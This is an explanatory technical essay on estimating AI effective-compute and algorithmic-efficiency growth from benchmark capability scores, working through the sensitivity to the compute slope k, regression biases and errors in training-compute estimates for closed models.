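# Errors and uncertainty ranges in estimates of effective-compute growth from benchmark scores

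## How effective-compute growth is computed from benchmark scores

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by counting better methods as if they were extra computing power. Developers can make a model more capable by using more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training it, or by finding algorithms and data that yield more capability per operation. Effective compute equals training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, relative to a reference year. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same definition. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020. In 2020 terms, the model's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer with 2020 methods would have needed that many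 operations to reach the same capability.

Efficiency growth is the yearly factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If efficiency growth is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP this year will take a third of that next year. Effective-compute growth is efficiency growth multiplied by the yearly growth factor of training compute. Published work uses the name "effective compute" for both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for the combined effect of better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms, which it puts at about 10 times a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, uses it for efficiency at the frontier alone, without the growth in hardware and spending. If the compute of the largest training runs grows about 4 times a year, as *From AGI to ASI* assumes, its factor of 10 leaves only about 2.5 (10/4) for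 efficiency growth. A reader who mistook the 10 for efficiency growth would conclude that effective compute grows 40 times a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both use efficiency growth to model whether AI could accelerate its own development. Forecasters also use it to judge when a given capability will come within reach of a given budget. The range of estimates matters because Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research as the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Their review of the evidence includes figures of both 3 and 10 times a year, and moving from the lower to the higher roughly doubles the return if research effort grows at the same rate (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

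### One capability score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score close to 100%. Models now pass through the range between these extremes on a typical benchmark within years or even months, so measuring progress over a longer period requires linking several benchmarks.

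Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined them with one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. The more widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, the lower its steepness and the more gradually scores rise with capability. In a plain-language summary of the work, Epoch AI compares the scheme to chess, where players and puzzles both have ratings. Psychologists use nearly the same equation for exam questions, under the name item response theory.

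Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) at 2.65. The scale is defined so that WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The equation predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 would score 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. The same 1.05 difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 24 points on the harder benchmark.

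Researchers observe only the scores, so Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α at once by searching for the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The method depends on overlap, because two models that were never run on the same benchmark can be compared only if each shares benchmarks with other models. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. This is a strength, because a steady rise in the scores over time is then a pattern in the data and not an assumption of the method.

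The units are arbitrary. Doubling every C and every D and halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same constant to all the capabilities and difficulties. Fixing the values for WinoGrande sets the scale, but another anchor would have worked as well, so "one unit of capability" has no meaning of its own. The choice of units doesn't affect the growth calculations below, because they use only ratios of quantities in the same units, but mixing units would make them wrong. Epoch AI also maintains an updated version of the score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in different units. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That figure can be combined only with a slope measured in index points, not with the slope given below.

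Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is also a simplification. They found that several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse.

### From capability scores to efficiency growth

To measure the speed of progress, researchers usually track the capability frontier, the models that had the highest capability score when released. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes this as the default in earlier work by Epoch and the evaluation group METR, and tests it against alternatives such as counting only the leading companies' main numbered releases. Ho and colleagues found that capability along the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5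 and GPT-5.

Turning units of capability into units of compute takes a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

F is the model's training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the rise in capability score for each unit rise in ln F, with algorithms held fixed. The remaining term, b, is the model's algorithmic quality, the part of its capability score that training compute does not explain. Solving for F gives

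F = exp((C − b) / k)

which is the compute that a developer with methods of quality b needs in order to reach the score C. Now let b rise by Δb over a year while C stays the same. The compute required falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k), and this factor is the efficiency growth:

efficiency growth = exp(Δb / k)

Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences in score within a family should reflect compute alone. They had enough data for three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average slope was k = 0.168, and the individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. At the average slope, ten times more training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability (0.168 × ln 10).

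They then used k to calculate b = C − k ln F for each model and measured how fast b rose among frontier models. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and so benefit from compute not counted in their own total. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k, which is 0.168, gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is 5.9, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

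The name "algorithmic quality" is too narrow for b, which is a residual that includes anything that raises a model's score without raising its recorded training compute. This includes new architectures, new training methods and better data, and Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the measured gain. Errors can also raise b, and with it the estimate of efficiency growth. This happens if analysts underestimate the compute of recent models, or if test scores improve faster than the underlying abilities.

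### The combined growth rate

The equation also allows a shortcut that needs no values of b. Suppose that frontier scores rise by s units a year and that the training compute of the frontier models grows by a factor of g each year. The growth in compute adds k ln g to the score, and the improvement in methods adds Δb:

s = k ln g + Δb

Dividing by k and exponentiating both sides gives

exp(s / k) = g × exp(Δb / k)

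On the right stands the growth of training compute multiplied by efficiency growth, which is the definition of effective-compute growth. Therefore

effective-compute growth = exp(s / k)

efficiency growth = exp(s / k) / g

With s = 0.55 and k = 0.168, the exponent is 3.27, and effective compute grows about 26 times a year. Epoch AI puts g at 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. The table shows both formulas applied to the central estimate of the frontier trend and to the two ends of its confidence interval, with k held at 0.168. These results are calculated from published numbers, and Ho and colleagues do not report them.

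| Frontier trend s (units a year) | Effective-compute growth (times a year) | Efficiency growth if g = 5 (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 0.55 | 26 | 5.3 |
| 0.67 | 54 | 11 |

The central value of 5.3 is close to the 5.9 calculated directly from b. The two calculations would agree exactly if the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, which is within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is little evidence that the estimates are accurate. Both calculations use the same capability scores and the same k, so an error in either would shift both results together.

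The division also combines figures from different sets of models. The trend s comes from the models with the highest scores, whereas estimates of g come from the models with the most training compute, which may not be the same ones. Epoch AI tracks the top five models by compute. Its older *Training compute of frontier AI models* used models that were among the ten largest when released, and found that training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. If compute grew more slowly among the top scorers than among the largest training runs, dividing by 5 underestimates efficiency growth.

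With the shortcut, calculating effective-compute growth requires compute figures only for the models that determine k. This is an advantage because many leading developers publish no such figures for their best models. The missing figures make it harder to divide the estimate of 26 into compute and efficiency, but they do not affect the estimate itself.

The exponent makes all of these results sensitive to small changes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units and about 2.4 years apart, or 0.44 units a year. A line through only those two models, instead of the whole frontier, implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 14 a year, roughly half the figure from the fitted trend.

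### Frontier progress and catch-up

So far, efficiency growth has meant progress at the frontier, which is how much the best models gain from better methods, beyond what they gain from more compute. Many published figures instead measure the catch-up rate, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. The two are easy to confuse because both can be described as "the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of X each year".

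The catch-up rate is easier to observe than frontier efficiency. Scher took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. At a score of 30, for example, five such models appeared between December 2024 and September 2025, and the line through them falls by a factor of about 17 a year. Frontier efficiency can't be observed directly because it depends on how capable a model would have been if somebody had scaled up older methods to today's budgets. Nobody ran those training runs, so researchers extrapolate from model families, which is the role of k in the formulas above.

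There are good reasons to expect the catch-up rate to be higher. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT language model with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation therefore cut the compute needed to nearly match BERT by a factor of more than thirty, but it would not have helped anyone build a better model than BERT with the same compute. Later developers also know that the capability is attainable, and sometimes they know how the first developer achieved it. On the other hand, Scher mentions that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods become especially valuable there, because matching their effect with old methods would take an enormous amount of compute.

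Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 times a year is for progress at the frontier. Scher's estimates for models from 2023 to 2025, which range from 16 to about 60 times a year depending on how one averages the score levels, are for catch-up progress. Part of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things.

### How to compare the errors

These growth rates are factors, so the natural scale for them is logarithmic. The unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude and growth of 26 times is 1.42. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that efficiency grows 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, since 2 and 50 are each a factor of five away from 10, although on an ordinary scale it extends 8 below the guess and 40 above.

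On an ordinary scale, one extreme value can dominate an average of growth factors. Scher obtained slopes at twelve score levels. Eleven correspond to factors between 2 and about 210 a year, and the other to about 30,000. The plain average of the twelve factors is roughly 2,500 a year, which isn't close to any of them. Averaging their logarithms gives 1.48 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 30.

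A logarithmic scale also suits the formulas. Efficiency growth is exp(s / k) divided by g, so its logarithm is s / k minus ln g, and multiplicative errors become additive. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a small error adds little to a large one. With k held fixed, the interval for s extends 0.31 orders of magnitude above the central estimate. The interval of 4 to 6 for the growth of training compute contributes at most 0.10 in that direction. Ignoring the difference between a 95% and a 90% interval, the two combine to about 0.32, so knowing the growth of training compute exactly would hardly narrow the result.

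A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, provided that the statistical model is correct and each repetition draws fresh data in the same way. It therefore covers the scatter of the points around the fitted line, but not an error that tilts the whole line. For the LLaMA family, Ho and colleagues report efficiency growth of 5× a year, with an interval of 2× to 10×. They derived that interval only from the scatter in the trend of b over time, treating k and each model's capability score and training compute as exact.

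The confidence interval for the frontier trend doesn't reflect the choice of which years to include. The trend of 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67, is based on data from 2023 onwards. There are sensible arguments for leaving out the sparser data from earlier years, but when Ho and colleagues added it, the trend fell to 0.42, which is below the original interval, and the new interval of 0.37 to 0.46 barely overlaps the old one. At the same k, effective-compute growth then works out to 12 times a year instead of 26.

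The intervals in this literature are also of different types. The range of 2 to 50 in the Epoch AI essay is a credible interval, which reflects what its author believes after weighing all the evidence, including doubts about the methods. Such an interval can be much wider than a confidence interval for the same quantity without contradicting it. The chosen percentage also affects the width. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval that expresses the same uncertainty.

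## The slope that converts score gains into compute

Ho and colleagues attribute a large part of the uncertainty in their results to the slope k, which converts the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year into growth in compute.

Small changes in k have large effects because k is in the denominator of an exponent. At k = 0.20, effective compute grows by a factor of exp(0.55 / 0.20), or about 16, each year. At k = 0.12, the factor is about 98. Both slopes come from model families that Ho and colleagues measured. The two factors are 0.80 orders of magnitude apart, whereas the ends of the confidence interval for the frontier trend are only 0.57 apart. Near the average slope of 0.168, lowering k by 1% raises the annual growth factor by about 3.3%, because s / k is about 3.3.

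A low k implies that effective compute grew quickly. Because a low k means that extra compute adds little capability, a developer with old methods would have needed a very large amount of it to match a year's gain in scores.

A lower slope k raises efficiency growth, exp(Δb / k), in two ways. It leaves more of the rise in scores to be explained by better methods, which raises Δb, and it converts each unit of Δb into more compute. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.26 a year with the slope of the LLaMA 2 family, 0.20, and by 0.40 a year with the slope of LLaMA 3.1, 0.12. If Δb had stayed at 0.26, the lower slope would have increased efficiency growth from about 4 to about 9 times a year. The published figure for LLaMA 3.1, which also reflects the larger Δb, is 20 times a year.

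### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Suppose that every model lay exactly on the trend, with five times more compute each year and scores that rose by 0.55. The data would then establish only one fact about the two causes:

k × ln 5 + Δb = 0.55

A slope of 0.20 with Δb = 0.23 satisfies this equation, and so does a slope of 0.12 with Δb = 0.36. The first pair implies efficiency growth of about 3 times a year, and the second about 20 times. Adding more models wouldn't help distinguish the two pairs if the new models lay on the same line.

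Only departures from the trend help to estimate k. The most useful comparison is between models that used the same methods and very different amounts of compute. If the capability gap between two models that used the same methods is uncertain by 0.1 units, a twofold difference in compute leaves k uncertain by 0.14 (0.1 / ln 2), which is nearly as large as k itself. A hundredfold difference reduces the uncertainty to 0.02.

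A deeper difficulty is that compute and date may not be separate causes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the apparent progress of algorithms over time may largely result from growing compute budgets.

### Estimates from model families

Ho and colleagues' main method compares only models with the same training recipe, one family at a time. The original LLaMA family has a slope of 0.18, which gives efficiency growth of 5 times a year (95% interval 2 to 10). LLaMA 2 has a slope of 0.20, which gives 4 times a year (1 to 10), and LLaMA 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives 20 times a year (7 to 50).

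Together the intervals run from 1 to 50, but this range is not a 95% interval. Each interval is calculated as if its family's slope were exact, so the uncertainty in k shows up only in the differences between families.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value because it implies much faster efficiency growth than the central estimates in earlier work, and they couldn't explain why the slope was so low. Distillation could lower the slope by raising the scores of small models, but as far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

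Keeping LLaMA 3.1 in the average seems right, because dropping a measurement for giving a higher result than earlier estimates would make any later agreement with those estimates meaningless. Without it, the average slope would be 0.19, and effective compute would grow about 18 times a year instead of 26. If training compute grows 5 times a year, efficiency growth would fall from 5.3 to 3.6 times a year. LLaMA 3.1's low slope could also be real, since new algorithms can change k itself, and then no single average would be right for all years.

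In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher objects that the estimate of k depends entirely on twelve models. Ho and colleagues had set aside a more direct way of measuring efficiency partly for lack of data, but Scher points out that the direct method used more models than the estimate of k does. All twelve models come from Meta, while most of the top scorers in the dataset come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The method assumes that extra compute raised those developers' scores as much as it raised Meta's.

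The effective sample size for estimating the average slope is closer to three than to twelve, because slopes differ so much between families. If the three slopes were independent draws from all the families that developers might have trained, the usual 95% interval for their mean would run from about 0.06 to 0.27. Effective-compute growth would then be between 8 and several thousand times a year. The upper figure is implausible, but three slopes that differ this much cannot rule it out without other evidence.

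Adding a fourth family narrows the interval considerably. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models in the dataset, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which has a slope of 0.15. The average slope barely changed, to 0.1625. The same calculation with four slopes gives an interval of about 0.11 to 0.22 for the mean, or effective-compute growth of 12 to 170 times a year. Three of the four families come from one company, so treating them as independent probably makes this interval too narrow.

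### All models, without the release date

Ho and colleagues also fitted a single line through all models with compute estimates, regardless of developer or release date. This gave them a larger sample but mixed different training recipes. The slope was 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), which implies efficiency growth of 2.7 times a year (1.1 to 6.5) at the capability frontier.

The interval for k is narrow because the sample is large, but the estimate is biased. Suppose that capability really follows

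C = c + k ln F + m t

where c is a constant, t is the release date in years and m is the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute, which is the same quantity as Δb. A regression that leaves out t does not recover k. On average it gives

estimated slope = k + m × d

where d is the slope of a line fitted to release date against ln F. In other words, d measures how much later, on average, a model with one more unit of ln F came out. Methods improve, so m is positive. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so d is positive too. The estimated slope is therefore too high, because compute gets credit for improvements in methods that arrived at the same time. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

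Even a loose connection between compute and date can produce a large error. Ho and colleagues' regression with the date included, described below, gives m = 0.37 and implies k of about 0.12. If both regressions used the same models, the increase in k from 0.12 to 0.22 requires d to be about 0.26 years. A model with ten times more compute would then have come out only about seven months later on average. Along the frontier, where compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

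An overestimate of k lowers the estimate of efficiency growth, in the extreme case to 1, which means no progress in methods, however fast they had really improved. This would happen if all models lay exactly on a trend in which compute grew by a factor of g each year. The regression without the date would then give a slope of s / ln g, so effective-compute growth, exp(s / k), would equal g, and dividing by g would leave efficiency growth of 1. With s = 0.55 and g = 5, that slope is 0.34. The actual estimate of 0.22 is lower because developers release models of many sizes at the same time.

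Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the bias pushes their estimate of k upward. Their value of 0.22 is therefore best read as a rough ceiling, which means that effective compute grows by at least roughly 12 times a year if scores rise by 0.55 units a year. The true k could still be above 0.22, because random errors in the compute figures push the slope down and offset some of the upward bias.

### Compute and date in one regression

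The obvious remedy is to fit capability to both compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this and found that capability at fixed compute rose by 0.37 units a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), while the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 20 a year (7 to 40). They don't state the slope, k, but dividing 0.37 by ln 20 gives about 0.12. If the 20 was rounded from a value between 15 and 25, k lies between 0.115 and 0.137.

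Including the date removes the bias from leaving it out, but it widens the interval. When two explanatory variables move together, a regression can estimate their joint effect well and their separate effects badly. This is collinearity. The standard error of k, which is the typical size of its random error, is approximately

σ / (√n × S × √(1 − r²))

Here σ is the scatter of capability scores around the fitted equation, n is the number of models, S is the standard deviation of ln F, and r is the correlation between ln F and release date. As r approaches 1, the last factor approaches zero and the error grows without limit.

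The table applies this formula to an invented dataset of 40 models with σ = 0.2, S = 2.5, s = 0.55 and an estimated slope of 0.17. Only the correlation changes from row to row.

| Correlation of compute and date | 95% interval for k | Effective-compute growth (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 to 0.195 | 17 to 44 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 14 to 72 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 9 to 430 |

At a correlation of 0.95, an analyst would need about ten times as many models to match the precision of the first row. The interval also widens much more at the top than at the bottom, because effective-compute growth rises at an increasing rate as k falls.

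Ho and colleagues give the same reason for using this regression only as a check. Algorithmic improvements and compute have grown together so closely that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Even with unlimited data, the date can stand in for the quality of methods only if all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's researchers assumed this in an earlier paper on algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI now describes the assumption as clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

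If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms and data, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute, and the slope k comes out too high. If smaller models get more capability from each operation, for instance because developers can tune them more carefully, k comes out too low and the figure of 20 times a year is too high.

### How much of the disagreement comes from k

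The published estimates range from 2.7 to 20 times a year, even though all of them use capability scores from the same framework. The table compares them with results from the shortcut formulas. Those results, in the last two columns, are calculated by changing only k, with s = 0.55 and g = 5.

| Method | k | Published efficiency growth (95% interval) | Effective-compute growth | Efficiency growth |
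|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, no date | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 12 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 16 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA family | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 21 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 98 | 20 |
| All models, with date | 0.12 (implied) | 20 (7 to 40) | 98 | 20 |

The last column closely follows the published figures, so almost all of the difference between the low and high estimates comes from different values of k rather than from how fast models improved on benchmarks.

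Two of the methods give a slope of 0.12, one by comparing models within the LLaMA 3.1 family and the other by a regression across the whole dataset. Their agreement doesn't confirm that value, because both estimates may be too low. The regression could give a low slope because small models are more efficient for their date, and the cause of the low slope in LLaMA 3.1 is unknown.

Other results in the same paper allow a check that uses neither families nor regressions on compute. Ho and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute needed to reach each band. This minimum fell by factors of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They also grouped models with similar training compute, within a factor of √2 of a reference level, and tracked the best score in each group. The best score rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

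If the equation C = k ln F + b holds, the two medians describe the same improvement, one in compute and the other in capability. Dividing the capability median by the log of the compute median then estimates the slope. The result, 0.4 / ln 10 = 0.17, is almost exactly the family average. Both groupings select the most efficient models, which inflates both rates, but part of that error cancels in the ratio. Even so, the data are too scattered to justify such a close match. A median of 0.3 units a year instead of 0.4 would have given a slope of 0.13.

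### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address Whitfill's objection by giving each major developer its own term in the regression. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language-model capability, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regress the logit of the score, ln(y / (1 − y)), on training compute, release period (one of three), and developer.

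Across all 809 models, ten times more compute raised the logit of the MMLU-Pro score by 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. This slope can't be compared directly with Ho and colleagues' slope, because in their framework the logit of a benchmark score is α × (C − D). A slope measured on one benchmark therefore also includes that benchmark's steepness α, and MMLU-Pro is not among their benchmarks. The ratio of progress to slope doesn't depend on the scale, however. Mertens and colleagues found that the methods shared by all developers became 7.5 times more efficient between the first period and the last. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, excluding any advantage that a developer kept to itself.

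The slope depends heavily on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression for 122 models from major developers and then split those models at the median training compute. The slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.12. Together with the period effects from the same regressions, these slopes imply that shared efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 among the smaller models and 51 among the larger ones, or by factors of about 1.4 and 11 per year. Part of this gap comes from the period effects, which are imprecise, especially for the smaller models. But the slope alone has a large effect, since combining the larger models' period effect with the smaller models' slope would give a factor of about 5 instead of 51.

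The slope may be lower because compute adds less to MMLU-Pro scores at large scale. It may also be lower because the compute figures for large closed models are unreliable, with some taken from a website's rough estimates. The regression results are consistent with either explanation.

The results also confirm that the release date is a poor substitute for the quality of a developer's methods. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Within a single developer, after allowing for the release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers that concentrate on smaller models appeared more efficient, although the relationship was not statistically significant. If it is real, it supports the suspicion that a regression on compute and date alone gives too low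 a slope.

Cunningham and colleagues give the most recent figure, from September 2026. They regress the Epoch Capabilities Index on the logarithm of compute, ln F, across models and find a slope of about 6.5 index points per unit. They mention no term for the release date, so the result probably has the same upward bias as Ho and colleagues' value of 0.22.

A slope of 6.5 index points per unit of log compute (natural log), combined with the recent frontier trend of 14 points a year, implies that effective compute grows by a factor of exp(14 / 6.5), or about 9, each year. If training compute grows 5 times a year, efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. The calculation mixes periods, because the 14-point trend starts in September 2024 and little compute data exists for models since that year. Even so, 1.7 is well below the factor of 3 that Cunningham and colleagues assume for efficiency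 growth in their model. A factor of 3 would require a slope of about 5.2 points (14 / ln(5 × 3)).

Their condition for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration also depends on the slope. One more index point must raise research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. With a slope of 5.2 and their other assumptions unchanged, the threshold would be about 19%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since early 2025 is 9%, below both thresholds.

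## Errors in training-compute estimates, especially for closed models

The slope k and the algorithmic quality b both depend on each model's training compute, which analysts usually have to estimate. Developers of open models tend to publish enough detail for a good estimate, but most models with the highest capability scores are closed, meaning their developers don't publish the models' size, data or training compute.

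### Counting operations and counting chips

For a language model, the standard estimate is

F ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training, including repeats. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token.

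The calculation is easy for an open model such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. A comment on the LessWrong post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* lists 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion tokens for it. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Using the full 235 billion in the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 11.

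If the size of the model or its dataset is unknown, analysts can count chips instead:

F = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that they reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its database handles missing figures, puts utilisation at 30 to 50% for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because developers often don't report utilisation.

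GPT-4 shows how this works for a closed model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format usually used for training. Assuming 95 days and a utilisation of one third, the result is

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

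Epoch AI lists the same value. Varying the training time from 90 to 100 days and utilisation from 30 to 50% gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵, which spans less than a factor of two. The greater risk is that the leaked figures are wrong.

### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its estimates, and each grade stands for a 90% interval. The last two columns of the table, calculated with k = 0.168, show how far an error at the edge of the interval would shift a model's algorithmic quality b, and how many years of frontier progress that shift equals if b rises by 0.297 a year.

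| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis | Shift in b | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | Reported directly, or only utilisation is missing | 0.18 | 0.6 years |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous | 0.39 | 1.3 years |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time | 0.58 | 1.9 years |

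Epoch AI's confidence grades are a rough guide to errors in compute. Each grade reflects the least certain of up to three recorded values, namely training compute, parameters and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size is uncertain. The grades also vary between Epoch AI's pages. Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but GPT-4 has a grade of Likely in the data for Epoch AI's capabilities index.

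Even for open models, errors in compute estimates can be large enough to affect k. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest LLaMA 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, which by the formula corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. If Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, its compute was about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 1.2 × 10²⁴. Using the lower figure would make a line through these two models 12% less steep. If the listed figure gave a slope of 0.12, this correction would lower it to 0.106 and raise effective-compute growth from a factor of 98 to about 180 per year. Ho and colleagues used a family of four models, so the effect on their slope would differ somewhat.

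### Estimates inferred from benchmark scores

For many closed models, analysts know neither the model's size nor the hardware used to train it, so they estimate its compute from similar models. Epoch AI started its estimate for Claude Opus 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model that probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. Opus 4 almost certainly took more, perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 1.5 × 10²⁶. If the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wrong, the one for Opus 4 probably is too.

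Some training-compute estimates are based on benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of other models from their scores. It combines this with information about the developer's resources where it has any. In an analysis of compute trends that used data from January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models from their scores, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had left these estimates out of its database because they were more speculative than most. Its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines benchmark scores with hardware details.

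These figures are reasonable for describing how much compute developers use, but putting them into a fit of scores on compute is circular. Suppose that the models with known compute follow the line C = k₀ ln F + b₀. The estimate for a new model with capability C is then

F̂ = exp((C − b₀) / k₀)

Rearranging gives C = k₀ ln F̂ + b₀, so the new model lies exactly on the old line, however much compute its developer used. Adding such models to the fit pulls the new slope towards k₀. Because these points have no scatter, they also narrow the confidence interval, even though they add no information about the slope.

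The circularity also hides progress in methods. Every model estimated this way has an algorithmic quality of b₀ by construction, so any improvement in its methods shows up as extra compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of 5.9 a year, the compute estimate for a model released a year after the reference models would be 5.9 times the true value. If analysts estimated the whole frontier this way from one fixed set of older models, they would find no efficiency growth.

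In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. He also found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones. If a new model scores 12 points above older models with the same training compute, an estimate of its compute based on that slope would be ten times too high.

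Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database lets them filter by estimation method. This filter can still miss indirect cases. If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rests partly on benchmark scores, so does the one for Claude Opus 4, even though Epoch AI describes the latter as a comparison between models. To reduce the error in the estimates themselves, Epoch AI compared leading models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

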